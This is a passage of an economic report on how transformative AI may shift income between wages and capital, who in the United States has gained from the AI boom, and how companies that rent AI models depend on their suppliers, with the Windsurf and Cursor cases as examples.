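where $\rho$ measures impatience, $p$ is the rate at which fortunes vanish, $\gamma$ measures how much people dislike postponing consumption, and $\alpha_{net}$ is capital's share of income after wear and tear. Automation raises $\alpha_{net}$, so it raises the return to wealth permanently.

This higher return can come at the expense of wages, because any gain in productivity has to go to somebody:

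$$d\ln \text{TFP} = (1-\alpha)\,d\ln w + \alpha\, d\ln R$$

Growth in productivity (TFP) is an average of growth in wages and growth in the rental price of capital, weighted by the shares of income going to labor and capital. In a model by Moll and colleagues, American automation between 1980 and 2014 raises productivity by only 2.5%. Capital starts with 34.5% of income and its rental price rises by about 10%, so it contributes about 3.5 percentage points to the average. That is more than the whole productivity gain, so wages must fall. In the simulation, output grows by 11% and the return to wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%, but average wages are 3% lower in 2020 and about 1% lower in the long run. If savers in the same model never require a higher return, average wages end up higher.

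This implies that wages are most likely to fall when AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. If productivity had risen by 5%, with the same rise in the price of capital, average wages would have risen by about 2%. Highly capable AI might therefore be safer for wages than mediocre AI, as long as people still have work to do.

Higher returns also widen the gaps in wealth, because the fortunes of people who avoid a disaster now grow faster. In a fuller version of the model, automating routine jobs raises an index of inequality among top incomes from 0.54 to 0.65. This means that of every 1,000 people above a given high income, the number with at least ten times that income would rise from about 14 to about 29.

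### When foreigners own the AI

None of this depends on where the owners live. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, bring in the border. Their production function is $Y = F(K, G(H, AI))$. Human thinking, $H$, and AI software supply the instructions, and physical capital carries them out. Physical capital here includes chips and robots. Foreigners own a fraction $\zeta_K$ of the capital and $\zeta_{AI}$ of the AI, so before any taxes

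$$\text{national income} = wH + (1-\zeta_K)\,rK + (1-\zeta_{AI})\,p_{AI}AI$$

where $r$ is now the rental price of capital and $p_{AI}$ the price of AI services.

Growiec and colleagues consider AI that only helps people, AI that does some essential tasks alone, and AI that does all of them. As long as some essential task needs a person, human work remains scarce and receives a substantial share of income. Once AI can do everything, labour's share goes to zero. Software's share does too, because software can spread to all available hardware. Hardware then becomes the scarce input, and its owners receive nearly all the income.

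If that is right, owning chips and data centres will matter more than owning models. This prediction fits the present, when free models trail the best ones by a few months but ownership of compute remains highly concentrated. But Growiec and colleagues leave market power out of their economic model. If competitors could not match a company's software, the company might charge far more than the software costs to run, even if the file itself were easy to copy.

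They then compare six policies. Five of them raise money for a universal basic income, the same cash payment to everyone, from different sources:

- taxes on capital, including compute and robots
- sales of permits to build compute and robots
- taxes on energy or land
- taxes on consumption
- taxes on AI use, sometimes called token taxes

Universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal stake that they cannot sell, ranks best because it alone narrows inequality in ownership as well as in income. Capital taxes and permits narrow inequality in income if the payments keep up with the growth of capital. Energy, land and consumption taxes do the same less reliably. A tax on AI use may work better than a capital tax at first, because so few people own AI, but it stops working as AI software's share of income disappears. The ranking is based on reasoning about which inputs stay scarce and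 includes no estimate of the size of any effect, so a government could not use it to set a tax rate.

In this model, foreign ownership lowers inequality within the country, because the richest claimants live abroad and do not appear in its statistics. It also lowers the country's total income.

### A country that imports most of its AI

A hypothetical country earns 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to domestic owners of capital. AI then doubles the country's output, and foreigners own 80% of the AI.

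| | Before AI | With AI | With a 25% tax on AI income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Payments to workers from the tax | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Domestic owners of capital | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Domestic owners of AI | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| **National income** | **100** | **120** | **140** |
| Foreign owners of AI | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| **Output** | **100** | **200** | **200** |

Gross domestic product doubles, because it counts everything produced in the country, whoever owns it. National income rises by only 20%, and wages fall by a third, leaving workers worse off than before. The country as a whole is better off than before, but poorer relative to the foreign owners.

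The tax raises 25, of which foreigners pay 20. If workers receive all of it, they have 65, more than the 60 they had before AI, and the domestic owners are still much better off than before too. If the government could tax only the domestic owners of AI, the same rate would raise 5 and leave workers with 45. Restoring workers' income to 60 would then take all domestic AI income.

Would the foreigners stay and pay? If the chips that serve this country could earn nothing elsewhere, their owners would rather keep 60 than leave. But if customers in another country would pay 80 after tax for the same computing time, the owners would leave unless local customers paid enough extra to cover the tax. The country would then be taxing itself. The scarcer compute is worldwide, the more likely this becomes. (Whether governments can collect such a tax at all is a further problem.)

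The effect on the country also depends on what the foreigners do with their 80. They might buy its exports, or its factories, land and houses. In the baseline of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a foreign owner of AI eventually buys the entire capital stock, partly because the simulated economy is closed and the owner has nothing else to buy. Adding trade produces a range of results. Still, if residents of the country above sold all their ordinary capital and spent the proceeds, its national income before any tax would fall to 60, far below where it began.

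### The dispute over runaway inequality

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes break it up. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future. Their essay drew an unusual number of replies.

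Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Rich people who accumulated capital therefore drove down their own returns and raised other people's wages. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robots to end this self-correction by pushing $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, above 1. The old estimates cannot settle whether they are right because such estimates are about traditional capital, as *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out in modelling a developing country that imports AI.

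If nearly all income came from capital, income would come to be distributed much as capital is. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They suggest that the coefficient for income could reach something like 0.95, compared with the highest national figure on record, South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. It could then keep rising, because the richest people save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to everyone else.

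Their argument about countries is more original. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers and little equipment, so each imported machine added a great deal to output. Once machines can run without workers, a large workforce no longer attracts investors, and countries' incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Natural resources would help only a little, since they earn about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

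Trammell and Patel predict that people who own no AI will lose enormously relative to those who do, but they don't predict that wages will collapse. In a note added in January 2026, they say that people may go on working after full automation and that wages "may even be very high". To remedy the relative loss, they propose a steep worldwide tax on capital.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that people will run out of paid work. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1% now. As farm work declined, people moved into other jobs, many of which people in 1810 could not have foreseen. In *AI and the Human Condition*, Thompson predicts that people will go on paying for things because a person made them.

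The economics of this objection are better than they sound. Trammell sets them out himself in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using a consumer whose satisfaction is

$$u(K, L) = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

where $K$ is now machine-made goods and $L$ is human performances. This consumer hardly cares about human performances, which can add at most 1 to a total of 11. Yet people get bored with machine-made goods as those pile up. With one unit of human work per person, labour gets 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine goods, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten.

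Trammell still expects labour's share to shrink towards zero. Land, antiques and weapons also stay scarce or keep their value, so the money could go to them. Watching a human performance takes time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. Most importantly, people keep inventing new things to want. Original Coca-Cola made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 but makes up under a fifth now, because rivals introduced so many other drinks. AI could help invent new uses for itself.

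That last point seems the strongest, but it rests on an analogy with soda drinkers, who have never had to choose between a human nurse and a flawless machine. The preference for people will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income, and could keep wages high for a long time. It would help the average worker less if most of the money went to a few stars, a possibility Trammell also raises.

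Thompson also asks why it would matter who owns the robots if AI can do everything and falling prices let everyone have everything. Part of the answer is that real wages already take prices into account. Growiec and colleagues note that people whose jobs AI can fully do will earn only what it costs to have AI do them. A worker who earns 20 an hour might spend half on rent and half on other things. If AI can do her job for 2 an hour, her pay falls to 2 as well. She would be just as well off if all prices also fell by 90%, but if her rent stayed the same and only other prices fell, the things she used to buy would cost 11 an hour. Lower prices help her only to the extent that she spends money on goods that AI makes cheap, and someone with no income still can't buy anything that isn't free.

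Thompson also thinks that worries about relative loss come down to envy, which overlooks the political side of the argument. Trammell and Patel worry that very rich owners could bend policy to suit themselves, and that a ruling elite with an obedient robot army would not need popular support. Thompson has a stronger case for doubting that today's property laws would survive such a transformation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* similarly lists unstated assumptions in Trammell and Patel's essay, including that people stay in control of their decisions and that everyone respects property claims of any size forever. If those assumptions fail, today's shareholders may not remain the owners, though people who hold no shares would have little reason to welcome that.

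Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labour's share need not fall to zero. With $\sigma$ above 1 but finite, it would reach zero only if capital grew forever, so each new machine would always have to earn its owner more than it costs. Fast progress raises that cost because this year's chips lose value when better ones arrive. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and savers want 3% on top, the return has to stay above 33% a year indefinitely. Albrecht thinks accumulation could easily stop at some point, with capital getting perhaps 60–80% of income.

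The obsolescence argument is weaker than it looks. Chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more work for the same money, so a fixed amount of saving buys more and more machine labour. Machines can therefore do more and more work even if their market value doesn't grow. But Albrecht is right in general that a world where labour gets 20% of income is very different from one where it gets nothing. The 20% world would probably come first.

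Albrecht also mentions land and energy as possible limits on capital. Scarcity of either undermines the forecast that owners of machines will end up with everything, but it doesn't protect workers. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, landowners take the gains and real wages fall, so people who own neither land nor machines are better off if land stays plentiful.

Competition among AI suppliers is more promising. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that innovators earn more than their costs when few others can enter the business, and that competition removes this surplus when entry is open. In the example of the importing country, suppose competition halved the income of AI's owners to 50 and the savings went to local businesses and customers. Foreigners would then receive 40, and national income would be 160, more than under the tax. But competition cannot remove the income that comes from owning something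 scarce. If chips are the bottleneck, rival AI suppliers will mostly bid up their price.

Albrecht also objects that taxing capital could lower wages. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will save less until the return before tax has risen enough to cover the tax. With less capital to work with, workers earn less. This effect is stronger the easier it is to build robots anywhere, so the assumptions that lead to explosive inequality also weaken the case for the tax. Worldwide coordination would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less. This is a serious problem for Trammell and Patel, who concede that the tax would slow growth. But Albrecht counts only the fall in wages, not what the government does with the revenue. When wages are a small part of income, workers who received the revenue could be better off even with lower pay. Savers are also less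 sensitive to returns in Moll and colleagues' model, so owners would bear more of the tax.

### Which assumptions make people poorer

For someone who lives on wages alone, the models give these results.

| Assumption | Wages | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI mostly complements people ($\sigma$ below 1) | Rise | None |
| AI replaces people fairly easily ($\sigma$ between 1 and about 3) | Rise | Relative |
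| AI can do every job, and ordinary capital keeps pace | Stay the same | Relative |
| AI can do every job, and ordinary capital lags | Fall, then recover | Absolute for years or decades |
| Savers demand higher returns, and AI is only a little cheaper than people | Fall slightly | Absolute |
| AI can do every job, and land or energy runs short | Fall | Absolute and lasting |

People who own no AI can fall behind owners under much weaker assumptions than those needed to make them poorer in absolute terms. They fall behind if AI replaces people more easily than past machines did and ownership stays concentrated. For them to become poorer and stay poorer, something such as savings, land or energy must also be scarce, so that its owners can take more than the whole gain from AI. In every row of the table, money from a tax or a stake in the capital could make up for lost wages.

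Countries are harder to impoverish than workers, because a country whose customers choose to buy foreign AI normally gains from the trade. In the example above, foreigners would have to take more than half of the doubled output before national income fell below 100. A country could still become poorer if it sold its assets to pay for consumption, or if it lost its export markets to rivals with better AI, as India's weavers lost theirs to British mills. Models of a single economy leave out the second risk.

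## Who in the United States has gained from the AI boom

The models differ on whether people who own no AI become poorer, but nearly all of them predict that owners will pull ahead if AI replaces people easily. The first real test is the United States since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI companies' shares then soared while millions of people began using AI at work. AI still does only a small part of American work, so the test covers only the early stage of automation.

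### Who owns the shares

The Distributional Financial Accounts of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimate how wealth is divided among richer and poorer US households. The poorest half of households owned 1.1% of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The top 10% owned more than 87%, according to a Yahoo Finance article reposted by marcus in *Richest 1% Has More Than The 90% At The Bottom, In USA*.

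In the third quarter of 2025, the top 1% alone owned about half of households' stocks and mutual fund shares, or $28.3 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The next 9% owned $20.9 trillion, according to its *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th* (2026). If those two sums make up 87% of the total, the total was about $57 trillion. Dividing it among roughly 133 million households gives these averages.

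| Households by wealth | Share of stocks and funds | Average per household |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | about 50% | $21 million |
| Next 9% | about 37% | $1.7 million |
| Next 40% | about 12% | $130,000 |
| Bottom half | 1.1% | $9,000 |

The top 1% held $4.4 trillion more in shares than a year earlier, or over $3 million more per household. Some of the increase may be new purchases, but most surely came from rising prices. The bottom half's portion of the stock market did not shrink in 2025. Rich households pulled ahead because more of their wealth was already in shares when prices rose. Shares made up about half of the top 1%'s wealth, so a 20% rise in prices makes them about 10% richer. The same rise makes American households as a whole less than 7% richer, because shares were a third of their wealth at the end of 2025. That third was a record, above the roughly 27% reached at the peak of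 the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

The top 1% held 31.7% of household wealth by late 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90%. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly to three years of stock market gains.

### How much of the rise came from AI

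Michael Cembalest, a strategist at the bank JPMorgan, estimated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced about 75% of the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's release. This figure is best read as an upper limit on AI's contribution, because it includes the whole rise in the share prices of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell office software and groceries.

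Nvidia's market value grew from about $0.4 trillion in November 2022 to $5 trillion in October 2025. That increase was perhaps a fifth of the whole index's gain, which gives a rough lower limit for AI's share. AI probably accounts for between a fifth and three-quarters of the gain, though some of the money would have gone into other shares if AI had never taken off.

Nvidia's gains rest on profits it has already made, which grew from $4.4 billion in the year to January 2023 to $72.9 billion in the year to January 2025 and have kept growing since. In the latter year, 56 cents of every dollar customers paid was profit. Competition would normally reduce such a high margin, so this is good evidence that owning the scarce input is profitable. The companies that make the models are in a different position. OpenAI's losses were widening in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027,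 or sooner, its CFO says*), so its owners' gains so far depend on future profits that may never come.

### Who could buy OpenAI and Anthropic

Anyone with some savings could have bought Nvidia shares in 2022, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private. American law generally lets private companies sell shares only to institutions, staff, and individuals who earn over $200,000 a year or have at least $1 million, excluding their home. Most people who qualified still had no chance to buy, because the companies chose their investors. Everyone else could own a small stake indirectly, through shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, or in Amazon and Google, which own parts of Anthropic.

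On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to go public (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The whole company was valued at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), so the offering amounted to only about 5% of it. Up to 20% of the offered shares were for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), which is about 1% of Anthropic at most.

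Much of Anthropic's growth in value went to its existing shareholders before the public could buy shares. Investors valued the company at $965 billion when it filed to go public in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). That valuation gave existing shareholders a paper gain of around half a trillion dollars in under six months.

Anthropic's shares were priced at $83 in its IPO. They opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). People who bought at the opening price were down 13% by the close. Retail investors who got shares in the offering together made at most about $3 billion that day, while earlier owners made about $240 billion on paper.

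OpenAI has also filed for an IPO, but *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that in June the company had made no final decision on timing. Its finance chief told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (Business Today, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in a post published with the filing that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few companies or governments. A listing would do little to achieve this unless share ownership became much wider.

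After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, OpenAI's charitable foundation 26%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. Later fundraising will have reduced these percentages. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Much of the money may therefore end up with charities, but the people those charities help would still not be owners. Staff with shares are the clearest case of workers who gained as owners, but they are few, and most were already highly paid.

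### Fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from monthly payroll records of individual workers, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. The records came from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. The researchers grouped workers by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI, which is high in software engineering and customer service, then tracked employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release.

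A firm that loses customers may stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. Adjusting for shocks to individual firms allows for this by, in effect, comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same employer. With this adjustment, employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones by September 2025. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

The August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which has data up to June 2026, puts the gap at 19%. Suppose 100 young people worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs in 2022. If the second group has since grown to 110, a 19% gap means that the first has shrunk to about 89, not that AI has put 19% of young workers out of a job. The 16% and 19% come from different calculations, so comparing them does not show how fast the gap has grown. On a consistent measure, it grew from 15%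 in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a Chinese article about the research.

The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It is largest in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace human tasks. Employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff, where people use AI mostly to help workers. A plausible reason is that employers give beginners the simplest work, such as finding, summarising and formatting information, which AI became able to do first. Fortune (2026) raises the concern that firms are removing the entry-level jobs in which people start their careers. If so, they may later run short of experienced people too.

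The revision found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. A YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 is consistent with that finding. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9% said AI had helped them get promoted, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). But workers often don't know why they lost a job, and the survey can't count jobs that employers never advertised.

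### Interest rates and other possible causes

ChatGPT was released while interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve raised rates from near zero in March 2022 to over 5% by mid-2023. Many jobs at these companies are also highly exposed to AI, so researchers could easily mistake a fall in hiring from other causes for an effect of AI.

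Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and for how strongly higher interest rates affect each job. The timing also counts against interest rates as the main cause. The Federal Reserve cut rates several times between September 2024 and December 2025, but the gap kept growing.

Other checks weaken the case that AI caused the gap. The revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results early descriptive signs, not estimates of what AI caused. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

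Several studies find that AI has had little or no effect on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study unemployment among graduates aged 22–25 in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among new graduates rises every summer, so they compared it with the previous four summers, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant increase. This was still true when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, although the broader measure put the rate nearly two percentage points higher.

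Both studies could be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, so she adds to the gap in programming jobs without adding to unemployment. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke in October 2026 of young people serving coffee instead of entering routine professional jobs. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reports that she still considered the overall effect on jobs positive. Fairlie and Wu may also have missed a moderate rise in unemployment, because the survey reaches few recent graduates in any one month.

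*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) followed everyone employed in Norway's private sector up to February 2026 and found almost no employment gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Norwegian firms can use the same AI models as American ones, so either they use them differently or something particular to the United States explains much of the American gap. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reports a result between these two. It finds a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among young workers, and infers that AI has raised overall unemployment only slightly.

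### Wages and the labour share

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted how many people they employed but changed base pay little. Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used logs of how people use Claude to compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. In heavily exposed occupations, they report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no effect on employment. They put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 per worker, so the 6.7% presumably means wages were about that much lower than they would otherwise have been.

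The two findings are difficult to reconcile. An occupation that hires fewer beginners should have higher average pay, since beginners earn the least. Edlich and Slok also find the largest losses among low-paid workers, 10.7% for the bottom quarter. Low-wage workers' pay had risen unusually fast when workers were scarce after the pandemic, and that growth slowed at about the time AI use began to rise quickly. Their comparison may not separate the effect of AI from this slowdown. The payroll study deserves more weight because it uses individual records.

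By the end of 2025, there was no sign that workers as a whole had become worse off in absolute terms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that average hourly earnings rose 1.1% more than prices over that year. A fall in real earnings in 2026 would be hard to blame on AI, because the war in Iran has raised energy prices.

Labour's share of income looks worse. In January 2026 the Bureau reported that it had fallen to 53.8% in the business sector outside farming, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Pay has risen while labour's share has fallen, as the models predict when AI replaces people fairly easily. But the share has been falling since about 2000, so AI cannot have caused most of the decline. The official figure also counts as pay much of the stock that companies give their staff, which makes the position of workers who own nothing look slightly better than it is.

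### What non-owners got as users, savers and taxpayers

Share prices leave out what people gain from using AI. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Across 82 million users, that came to about $97 billion of benefit in 2024, beyond what users paid.

The estimated benefit of using AI is nearly $1,200 a year for a typical user. A household in the bottom half, with $9,000 in shares, would make $1,800 from a 20% rise in the market. Poorer Americans may therefore have gained about as much from using AI as from owning shares. But they can't spend the benefit of using AI on rent, and the estimate relies on people's answers to questions, which are a rough guide at best. The low prices may not last, since OpenAI's investors are in effect subsidising its users.

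Pensions spread the gains more widely than ordinary shareholdings do. The table above leaves out workplace retirement accounts, which the Federal Reserve counts separately. Households in the top 1% but outside the top 0.1% own 10.6% of these accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026), compared with about 26% of shares and funds. The second figure is the top 1%'s share minus the top 0.1%'s, which comes from the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). These households' share of retirement accounts is still about twelve times their share of the population. People who rely on Social Security, the state pension, get nothing from rising share prices, because its trust funds hold only government bonds.

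The US government has so far collected fairly little of these gains in tax. Nvidia recorded $11.1 billion in income tax in the year it made $72.9 billion in after-tax profit, and some of that tax went to other countries. Shareholders pay tax on rising share prices only when they sell, and if they die first, their heirs never pay income tax on the gains made before the death. Most of the top 1%'s extra $4.4 trillion has therefore brought the government no revenue yet.

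### The IMF's warning

Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, and the IMF's Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, warns that AI "could also reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base". She presents this as a risk to plan for and writes that AI has so far had no apparent impact on the job market. But she cites IMF research that found employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10% in occupations highly exposed to AI in Asia and the Pacific. The American payroll data fit that pattern, with an effect in some occupations that is too small to see in the national totals.

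Georgieva also warns of a crash. Data-centre companies invest in AI laboratories, which pay them for computing power. These companies now issue 10% of new bonds from financially sound borrowers, up from under 1% two years ago. If AI earnings disappoint, owners will lose the most money, but falling investment could also put people out of work, including many who never owned shares.

The American evidence so far strongly supports relative loss. Owners of shares have gained trillions of dollars while average pay has risen slowly. The evidence for absolute loss is much weaker and mostly concerns young people trying to enter a few occupations. Even the relative loss reflects ownership of shares more than ownership of AI in particular, since any long boom in share prices would have widened the gap between a household with $21 million in the market and one with $9,000.

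## Companies and people who rent AI from its owners

Shares in an AI company bring income, and control of its models also brings the power to decide who may use them, when and at what price. Few businesses will ever own a frontier model, so most rent one, sometimes from a competitor. Makers of AI coding tools were among the first to have serious problems with renting from a competitor. Their tools relied largely on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell coding tools.

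### How Windsurf lost Claude and got it back

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf, whose coding tool competed with Anthropic's Claude Code, said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. Days earlier, news had leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed this was the main reason. Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. The shortage may well have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access rather than another customer's.

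Windsurf could replace part of what it lost. Its users could still use Claude through their own Anthropic accounts, and Windsurf temporarily cut its price for Google's Gemini. But it had no direct access to the Claude 4 models at launch, while Cursor, Devin and other rival tools apparently did, according to The American Bazaar.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, Garfinkle (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and several senior researchers in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition*. Cognition then announced that Windsurf had full access to the latest Claude models. Anthropic apparently cut Windsurf's access earlier because it objected to OpenAI, a rival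 developer of frontier models, as the owner. Ordinary rivalry can't explain the cut, since Cognition also competes with Claude Code.

### How Cursor stopped renting

Cursor was a much bigger customer. In *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese account of the company's rise, 鲍 relays an employee's estimate that Cursor once brought in 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic executives reportedly assured Cursor that Claude Code was mainly a research project. By February 2026, Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor. The 40–50% figure is second-hand, but even at half that share, Cursor would have been one of Anthropic's most valuable customers, and Anthropic still competed with it.

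A supplier in this position can make a customer unprofitable while still selling to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a typical subscriber uses AI that costs the supplier $12 a month to provide. The supplier charges outside coding tools $30 for it but sells its own tool for a flat $20. An outside tool that matches the $20 price loses $10 on every subscriber. The supplier earns $8 from each of its own subscribers and $18 from each of the outside tool's, so it benefits from the outside tool staying in business for as long as investors cover the losses. Cursor reported a similar problem. Its gross margins were negative, according to 鲍, and its suppliers' cheap flat-rate plans left it little freedom to set its own prices, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*.

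In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff that the company had to build its own model. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further on programming to make Composer 2. Cursor didn't mention Kimi in the launch announcement and confirmed the model's origin only after users spotted references to Kimi. About a quarter of the compute used to make Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

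Cursor's Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $2.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. On Cursor's own test, it beat Opus 4.6 and came close to GPT-5.4. A company's own test is weak evidence, but the next version, Composer 2.5, also did well on public tests. It scored 79.8% on a test of fixing software in several languages, against 80.5% for Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for GPT-5.5, according to handyai's *Model Drop*. On a test of using a computer's command line, it matched Opus 4.7 but trailed GPT-5.5 by 13 percentage points.

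Moonshot could not take back a file that Cursor had already downloaded, so Cursor no longer needed American models for much of its work, but it still needed chips. In April SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). SpaceX chose to buy, and when the purchase closed in August, Cursor (2026) said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips. Cursor is training new models from scratch on SpaceX hardware and may soon stop relying on Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

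Two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It said it lacked trust in Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, because his other companies had allegedly violated contracts (The Information, *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*). Cursor had about eleven weeks' notice and already offered Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceXAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). It was therefore much better prepared than Windsurf had been.

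Cursor's shareholders made very large gains from a business that rented AI, its main input, which is evidence that renters can gain from AI too. But Cursor kept its market position by becoming part of a company that owns AI, and few renters have customers and data worth $60 billion to offer in exchange for chips.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes suppliers' power over access as "private governance", because terms of service can work like rules that customers cannot realistically negotiate. The danger is greatest when the service is important, the supplier is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and customers have no effective appeal. Windsurf had no appeal, but it could still use Gemini, and Anthropic explained its decision publicly. A hospital that had spent years fitting its records and staff training to one company's model would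 be far worse off.

### Models that most customers cannot rent

Some models are not available to most people at any price. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix those flaws before attackers had a similar model.

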